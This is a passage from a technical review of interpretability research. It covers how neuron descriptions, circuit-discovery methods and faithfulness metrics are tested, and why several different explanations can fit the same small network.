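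A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, complicates both claims. Suppose neuron R adds the whiskers and piano inputs and passes the total to the cat score, while neuron S copies the piano input and subtracts it from the score. "Cat" is an incomplete activation claim about R, because pianos activate R too. The effect claim is also harder to test. On a photograph of a piano, R adds 1 and S subtracts 1, so the score is 0. Ablating R lowers the score to −1. This effect is real, but it occurs because R no longer offsets S's subtraction, not because the photograph contains a cat.

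### How a language model writes and scores a description

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 300,000 neurons, far too many for people to describe by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to a stronger model, GPT-4. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and find excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.
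2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activations, and have it write a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and a set of excerpts without the activations, and have it predict the activations.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Nobody alters the neuron or looks at the network's output at any point. A high score is therefore evidence for an activation claim only.

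In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions on both counts. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each description, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

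The neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons (a recall of 0.50). One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Within this top-scoring group, the GPT-4 score had almost no relation to accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1), though a strong correlation is unlikely when the scores are so similar.

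A wrong description can score well because of how Bills and colleagues chose the excerpts for scoring. They used ten for each score, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description fits them perfectly. Only an excerpt with "2001" can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, although its precision on an even mix of the two years would be 0.5.

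Huang and colleagues tested the effect claim with interchange interventions. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one it takes on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran these swaps on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals. Each time they swapped a chosen percentage of the neurons, ranked by the score of the relevant description.

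On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons, though neurons with descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons mediate the concepts in their descriptions, and no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

However, ranking neurons by how selectively they were active on the relevant words in the test sentences worked much better. The top 20% in the first layer then accounted for 80% of that layer's effect. Directly measured activation was therefore informative about effect, at least for groups of hundreds of neurons, so the failure may lie partly in the descriptions. These results also come from one old model and a handful of tasks.

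### Scores that can detect a wrong description

The "2000 and 2001" problem is one case of a more general fault. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate it with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. They score four descriptions of the neuron by precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

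| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. One removes half of a concept's correct labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases. They tested 18 metrics on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for over 90% of neurons in every test. Only five did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which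 combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Correlation passes the test only if the sample of inputs is fair. When the researchers added false labels, it fell for 99.9% of real neurons if inputs were drawn uniformly, but for only 60% if half were drawn from those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in the GPT-4 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found high scores alongside poor accuracy. Plain accuracy fails the test because most concepts are rare. If a neuron is active on one input in a thousand, a description that predicts it is never active is 99.9% accurate.

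Tests that generate new inputs have their own bias because they don't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce pictures of each proposed concept and measured how often the pictures activated the neuron. Pictures of "curly dense coat" activated one neuron 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" 26%, so the test can be used to reject bad guesses. For the image classifier ResNet-50, their descriptions averaged 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. But this rate is a form of precision, so if a neuron is active on all curly coats, the narrower description "curly-coated poodles" would score just as well.

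Even a good metric gives only an estimate from a sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error by treating the search for a concept that fits a neuron as the reverse of training a network to fit a concept. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every candidate concept is within

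r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true score, where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of sampled inputs. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The highest-scoring candidate is then at most 2r, or 0.046, worse than the truly best one.

For IoU, only the images that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards n. If there are 500 such images, r rises to 0.10 and the possible shortfall to 0.21. Accuracy therefore has the tighter guarantee, although it fails the sanity checks that IoU passes.

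Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They randomly resample the image collection 100 times, allowing repeats, and label the neuron each time. They then collect labels, starting with the most common, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains the right concept, provided the concept is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin.

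The margin is a substantial assumption. The paper's motivating example is a chest X-ray model with a neuron that appears to respond to lung opacity but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the two always occur together in the sample, neither label can score higher than the other. The guarantees also cover only activation, so they would hold even for a neuron that never affects the output.

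### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote separate descriptions of what activates a neuron and what it does to the model's output. They did the same for features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. One SAE feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model produce words about war. Neither description is wrong, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

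The researchers compared three sources of evidence, and in each case a language model turned the evidence into a description:

- **MaxAct** uses the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
- **VocabProj** multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses most.
- **TokenChange** fixes the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

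In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of text that the network had produced with different units amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

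MaxAct, the input-based method, did best on the input test, while the output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, did better on the output test. For neurons in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MaxAct passed the input test 85.6% of the time, TokenChange 74% and VocabProj 71.2%. For learned features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2, VocabProj passed the output test 56.5% of the time, TokenChange 54.9% and MaxAct 49.2%. Combining methods usually worked better than using any single one, but even the best combinations passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% for units in MLP layers.

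Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 learned features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23% the two fitted together as in the trade war example. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. What activates a feature is therefore usually a clue to what it does, but for this last group it was no help, even though both descriptions were correct.

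This matters for steering, which means changing a unit's activation to push the output in a chosen direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave learned features in Gemma 2 two scores, one for how well a feature's top tokens matched its activations and one for how well they matched its effects. Features with high effect scores steered the model well, while those with high activation scores steered it relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

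A claim about what activates a neuron also depends on which inputs are considered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 learned features in Gemma 2 that no text in a reference dataset had activated, and wrote prompts based on what the features did to the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token, so it is unclear whether ordinary text would ever activate these features.

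### Reading both sides from the weights

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) analyze a neuron's weights, so they don't have to choose which text to use. A neuron in a modern language model has "reading" weights, which determine its activation, and "writing" weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. Either set can be converted into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the weights represent a single concept, a few related tokens tend to have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a direction near the original weights that has this pattern, called a vocabulary channel. It then masks that channel's tokens and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights.

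The researchers tested 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. For 46% to 71% of channels in the reading weights, depending on the layer, text that fitted the channel's description activated the neuron more than other text did. The figure for SAE-based descriptions was 33% to 49%. Removing a channel from the reading weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on inputs assigned to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on others. This follows partly from the set-up, because the researchers assigned each input to the channel it aligned with best, and removing a channel has the largest effect on inputs that align with it.

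To test the writing weights, they inserted them into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and counted the words it produced. Removing a channel cut the number of that channel's own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. This is good evidence about what the writing weights contain, but a weaker test of the neuron's effect on ordinary text, where later layers can amplify or cancel what it writes.

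The channels also partly separate the unrelated concepts in a polysemantic neuron. Given an activating input and five channel descriptions, a judge model picked the right description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the reading-side channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations. A judge preferred these to the best activation-based descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons on moderately activating text.

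### A neuron that changes the answer

Huang and colleagues found no single neuron with the effect they were looking for, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found one in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they gave the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used an attribution method to find the neurons that contributed most to the answers, then read automatically generated descriptions of those neurons and grouped the neurons by apparent role. One group, "say a capital", included neuron 8079 in layer 23, which was described as 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'.

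The researchers multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from Austin to Texas. The new answer is the one expected if the model skipped the step from state to capital, which is stronger evidence for the label than a drop in accuracy, since almost any damage could lower accuracy.

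Arora and colleagues chose this neuron because it had the highest attribution in its group, so they already had an estimate of its effect and were not relying on its activation description alone. In the Dallas example, they also steered each group as a whole, and steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, even though the group's descriptions were plausible. All 50 questions ask for a capital, so the result for this neuron does not establish what it does in other contexts.

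### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. They also reported that intervening on these neurons affected how readily the model went along with users.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, with three sets of 2,000 questions. They asked each question ten times, kept those the model got right every time or never, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the activations of 348,160 neurons. The classifier used only two to nine of them.

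Given one hallucinated and one correct answer, the classifier correctly identified the hallucinated one 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

The evidence about the neurons' effects was weaker. Setting the nine selected neurons to zero in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. The drops from the unaltered models were statistically significant, but they don't fit the name "hallucination neurons", because switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. Cavus and colleagues did not rule out that the intervention made the models slightly worse at everything.

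The choice of neurons was not unique either. Of 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier left out. When the researchers retrained the classifier on resampled data, pairs of selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either one. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

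The training method explains much of this. It penalises the classifier for the sum of the absolute weights it gives to neurons, which drives most of the weights to zero. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on either one incurs the same penalty as 0.5 on each, so which one the classifier keeps depends on small accidents in the data. A penalty on squared weights is smaller when the weight is split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights, at most 25% of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

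The selected neurons therefore belong to a larger group that carries information about hallucination. The claim that their activation predicts hallucinations can be true even if they are not special, so the claim that hallucination is located in them needs different evidence.

### Which test suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is active on X and little else | Correlation, F1 or IoU over a fair sample of inputs | It is often inactive on X or active on other things |
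| Raising its activation pushes the output towards X | Steering, compared with steering other neurons | The output moves elsewhere, or other neurons do the same |
| The network relies on the neuron for X | Ablation, compared with ablating random neurons | Performance on X does not fall, or falls as much for random neurons |
| The neuron carries the value of X that the network uses | Interchange interventions | The output does not follow the swapped value |
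| These neurons in particular carry the information | Repeated selection on resampled data, and a search for correlated neurons | A different set predicts equally well |

Success on one test can still be some evidence for another claim, but how much depends on how the researchers chose the units. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) took the learned features with the largest coefficients under a statistical discovery score and compared those coefficients with the effects of steering the features slightly. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. Across four sets of comparisons, the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, so at worst the coefficient predicted the direction of the output's change no better than chance. An attribution score did predict the effects of steering the same features.

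## Whether a circuit reveals the computation it carries out

Few behaviours of a network depend on a single neuron, so researchers also look for the circuit that produces a behaviour. Even when they find the correct circuit, they may still not know what its parts compute. For example, adders A and B both rely on neurons 1 and 2 but take different steps. Those networks are hand-made, so researchers need experiments to find out whether circuits in trained networks have the same ambiguity.

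### Finding a circuit and scoring it

The search for a circuit starts by representing the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph with at least one path from an input to an output. In a transformer, each component can take as input what all earlier components have added to the residual stream, so the number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges among these components, the input and the output, which is too many to test every subset.

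Much of the research uses a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task by hand in 2022, and later methods try to automate the search. One of them, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and dropping those that make little difference. As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, testing edges individually becomes impractical in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of every edge from the slope of the output. Their own method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several steps, much as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. (Some researchers trace circuits in a trained substitute for the network, which raises problems of its own.)

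To score a circuit, researchers keep the signals on its edges, replace the signals on all other edges, and compare the output with that of the intact network. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. A common way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(t) × ln[ p(t) / q(t) ]

Here p(t) is the probability that the intact network gives token t, q(t) is the probability when only the circuit is working normally, and the sum runs over all tokens. The faithfulness score is the negative of the average D over many prompts, so 0 is perfect and lower is worse. If the intact network gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, a circuit that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.04, one that gives 50% each has 0.37, and one that swaps the two names has 1.76.

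Another common score uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It divides the gap between the circuit's logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same gap in the full model. A result of 100% means that the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the full model does. Both scores use only the outputs, so a good score is evidence of behavioural faithfulness.

### Sufficient, complete and minimal

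These scores test whether a circuit is sufficient. Wang and colleagues also asked whether their circuit was complete and minimal. A complete circuit contains every part that the network uses for the behaviour, and a minimal circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, note that checking either property involves searching through other possible circuits, so both take more work to check than sufficiency.

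*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a small network in which some of the three properties hold without the others. Nodes A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. X therefore reaches the output by two routes, either of which is enough on its own.

| Circuit | Output with other nodes set to 0 | Sufficient | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
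| A only | X | Yes | No | Yes |
| B only | X | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | X | Yes | Yes | No |

Requiring a minimal circuit rules out the only complete one. It also does not distinguish between the other two, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. Further experiments rule out both of these. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the intact network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

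Redundancy like this can also cause a circuit search to miss parts. Ablating either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tests each part separately would classify both as unimportant. A method that tests parts one at a time and permanently removes those it classifies as unimportant would drop whichever it tried first and keep the other. A researcher interpreting the remaining circuit would think that the network copies X along one path, and would miss the OR at the end. Real language models have backup routes too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which other parts compensated for an ablated one, known as the hydra effect.

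### How the rest of the network is disabled

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the way researchers disable the rest of the network. They listed six choices, including whether to replace a part's whole output or only the signal on one edge, what to replace it with, and whether to do so at every token of the prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies they looked at had made the same choices.

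Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of whole parts with averages and allowed for the token positions at which each part of the circuit was supposed to work. Replacing the signals on individual edges instead raised the score substantially. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring token positions. The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with individual edges at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%, which means the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was larger than the full model's.

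Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task a circuit has to perform. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. The circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which preserves the positions because they are the same in every input, but must include it under zero ablation, which erases them.

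Three automated methods failed to fully recover the zero-ablation circuit, which earlier researchers had treated as the right answer. But those methods used resampled values or approximated them, and when Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three had recovered it perfectly. So even when researchers know the exact program, which edges belong to the circuit depends on the ablation they use.

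### How much the circuit itself varies

Mahale varied many of these choices at once. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit is of little use for this if two competent analysts would file different ones. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, including the search method, ablation, metric, prompts and random seed. Every setting came from published code. Just under half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

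Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mostly in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the edges in either circuit were in both.

Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Circuit size had a larger effect. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches had found something real about the model, but they did not consistently locate the source of the behaviour.

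Much of the disagreement is between circuits that barely work, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-2 small contains thousands of equally good IOI circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on just 51% of examples. The larger circuits are more informative, because they were right on up to 95% of examples. If they were all the same computation in different places, they should tend to fail on the same prompts. Mahale found almost no such tendency. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 90.5% of prompts, and the observed agreement reached only 92%. This is not conclusive evidence of different computations, however, because different ablations may add different errors. The study covers one model and one task.

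Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, investigated why EAP-IG can select different edges when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. EAP-IG scores an edge by multiplying the total change in an activation by the average slope along the path between two inputs, even if the activation changed only on a short stretch of that path.

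Averaging the slopes can rank branches in the wrong order. Suppose one branch of a network adds the square of its activation to the output, and this activation rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays there. The branch adds 1 to the output, but its average slope is 1.5, so it scores 1.5. Another branch adds 1.2 at a steady rate and scores 1.2, so it ranks lower despite its larger effect. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each slope by how much the activation changed at that point, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 1.2. In their experiments, the circuits CEAP found from separate samples overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

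A better scoring formula does not remove the variation that comes from rewording. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to follow a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and their circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The researchers also tried models trained to have few connections, hoping these would use one circuit for every template, but they still used different ones.

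Wu and colleagues infer that the models use redundant algorithms for what a person would treat as a single task. The circuits alone do not establish this, because a network could carry out the same steps in two places. The results do show that averaging over many templates can produce a circuit that the model does not use as a whole for any single template.

Some of the variation in scores between prompts comes from how the score is calculated. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the IOI circuit apparently recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the model's logit difference. Such scores divide the circuit's change in preference by the model's. If the model's preference changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.4, the circuit recovers 80%. If the model's changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.101, the gap is still 0.1, but the circuit recovers 10,100%. Wu and colleagues found that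 extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the model barely showed the behaviour, so these scores are weak evidence against a circuit.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes what happens inside it, because parts of the circuit receive some of those signals. Suppose a neuron in the circuit receives 4 from another part of the circuit and 2 from outside, subtracts 3, and applies ReLU. Its activation is normally 3. If an ablation replaces the outside signal with −2, the total falls to −1 and the neuron becomes inactive, although the ablation did not target it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit can therefore score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it matches what the network normally does.

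Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and ten small models with known mechanisms. For each task, they compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They computed each circuit's faithfulness score on one set of prompts, usually with KL divergence. On a separate set, they resampled the values outside the circuit and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For one task, comparing years, they instead measured how often the circuit answered correctly. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

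The table gives results for circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models. Both measures use resampling. Edge-SP learns through training which edges to keep.

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average shortfall of the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

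The misranked circuits were therefore usually close in quality. Other ablations could cause much larger mistakes. Geng and colleagues also edited the published circuits by swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. On the year-comparison task, resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

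To test whether context distortion was responsible, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the same set also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, typically those arriving at a single part. This is good evidence that the replacement signals affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence about how often distortion is the main cause, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and many of the rankings were close.

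The second measure does not directly test the mechanism either, because it too replaces signals outside the circuit, and it compares only answers. It disagrees with KL divergence partly because the two measures count different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence below 0.001 but the wrong answer, while one that gives 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.49 and the right answer. Neither circuit is obviously worse. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, so their results concern how well circuits reproduce behaviour. The results do not show how often the better-behaved circuit was also the one the model used.

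### One small network and 45,543 interpretations

Even an undisputed circuit may not determine the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues studied this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. A network could compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and require both. Or it could compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

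The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found that 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. An activation can take many values but a gate outputs only 0 or 1, so every interpretation needs a cutoff between the two. The gates also have to be consistent, meaning that computing a gate's output from the gates before it gives the same result as reading it from the neuron's activation. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across all circuits.

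Méloux and colleagues list some interpretations of another XOR network of the same size, and these show how one neuron can have several. A neuron in the first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. If activity above 0.321 counts as on, the neuron is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are 0. If the cutoff is −0.003, it is a NAND gate, which is on unless both inputs are 1. Both descriptions are accurate, because the neuron has three levels of activity and a gate can represent only two.

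The choice of cutoff can also change how we explain the whole calculation. In the same network, a neuron in the second layer receives signals from a NAND and a NOR. With a cutoff of 0.777, it repeats the NAND. With a cutoff of 0.987, it is on when the NAND is on and the NOR is off, which is XOR. The neuron therefore finishes the calculation under the second interpretation but only contributes a step to it under the first.

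Other interpretations hardly differ. With the lower cutoff, the second-layer neuron also fits the description "NAND or NOR", which is equivalent to plain NAND because NAND is on whenever NOR is. Méloux and colleagues count the two descriptions separately, so 45,543 overstates the number of interesting alternatives. But the disagreement over where the network completes XOR is real, and neither the circuit nor its perfect score resolves it.

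Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the main network for mappings that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings that also met a minimality condition, with at least one for each algorithm. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore did not identify a unique algorithm either.

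In the second network, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR and found a valid mapping for only four. Evidence from inside the network therefore ruled out 52 formulas that the outputs alone could not have ruled out, since all 56 give the same outputs. The researchers still could not tell which of the four to believe, or where in the network each one would be located.

### What changes with size and with more tasks

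Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different widths. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The true number of interpretations is higher, because the researchers skipped the circuits that kept most of the network.

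Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number fell significantly up to four gates and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer free for each task.

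These results make it hard to predict what happens in a language model, which is far larger than the XOR networks but also learns far more tasks. The problem may not carry over, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should demonstrate why. They also studied an intermediate case, a network with two layers of 128 neurons followed by several small layers, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. The last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

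The evidence from GPT-2 small gives the critic little support on location, because the circuits in Mahale's and Wu and colleagues' studies differed so much. It does not settle the question about algorithms, because neither study tried to list the procedures that each circuit might be carrying out.

### Whether one explanation is needed

The problem might not matter if an explanation only has to be useful for predicting and controlling the network. On this pragmatic view, two explanations that are equally useful can coexist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction need not conflict. They count explanations as incompatible only when they concern the same behaviour at the same level but attribute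 different steps to the network or place the same steps in different parts of it.

The pragmatic reply works only for predictions that people have checked. In the network with two routes for X, the circuits "A only" and "B only" both predict the output perfectly. Someone who believed the first and wanted to stop the behaviour would switch off A, and the output would not change. Controlling the network therefore sometimes requires knowing about both routes. But if two explanations lead to the same answer to every question that matters to a user, the user does not need to choose between them.

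Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it would mean rejecting a completely different account of the network for having one extra node. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In the network with two routes, it means choosing two incomplete circuits over the complete one.

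A realist, who thinks that a network carries out one particular algorithm, can accept every result here, because many explanations can pass a test without all being true. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist who wants to say which algorithm the network uses needs evidence that singles it out. Without that evidence, the realist can honestly report only the whole set of candidates that passed.

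Better experiments can rule out more candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on circuits in small logic-gate networks, reports that counterfactual tests distinguished candidates better than observation or intervention alone. In the network with two routes, forcing each node to 1 identified the complete circuit, but only because the routes were already known. In a large network, backup routes may operate on only some inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will expose them.

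## Replacement models that match a network by computing differently

A network's own parts are hard to interpret, so many researchers train a second model whose parts are easier to describe, substitute it for some of the network's layers, and trace circuits in it. A circuit can describe this replacement model exactly and still be wrong about the network, because training rewards the replacement for matching the network's activations, and there is often more than one way to produce them.

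### From describing activations to imitating layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only describe activations. They address superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. (Two neurons can hold three concepts as three directions in a plane, provided the concepts rarely occur together.) An SAE takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

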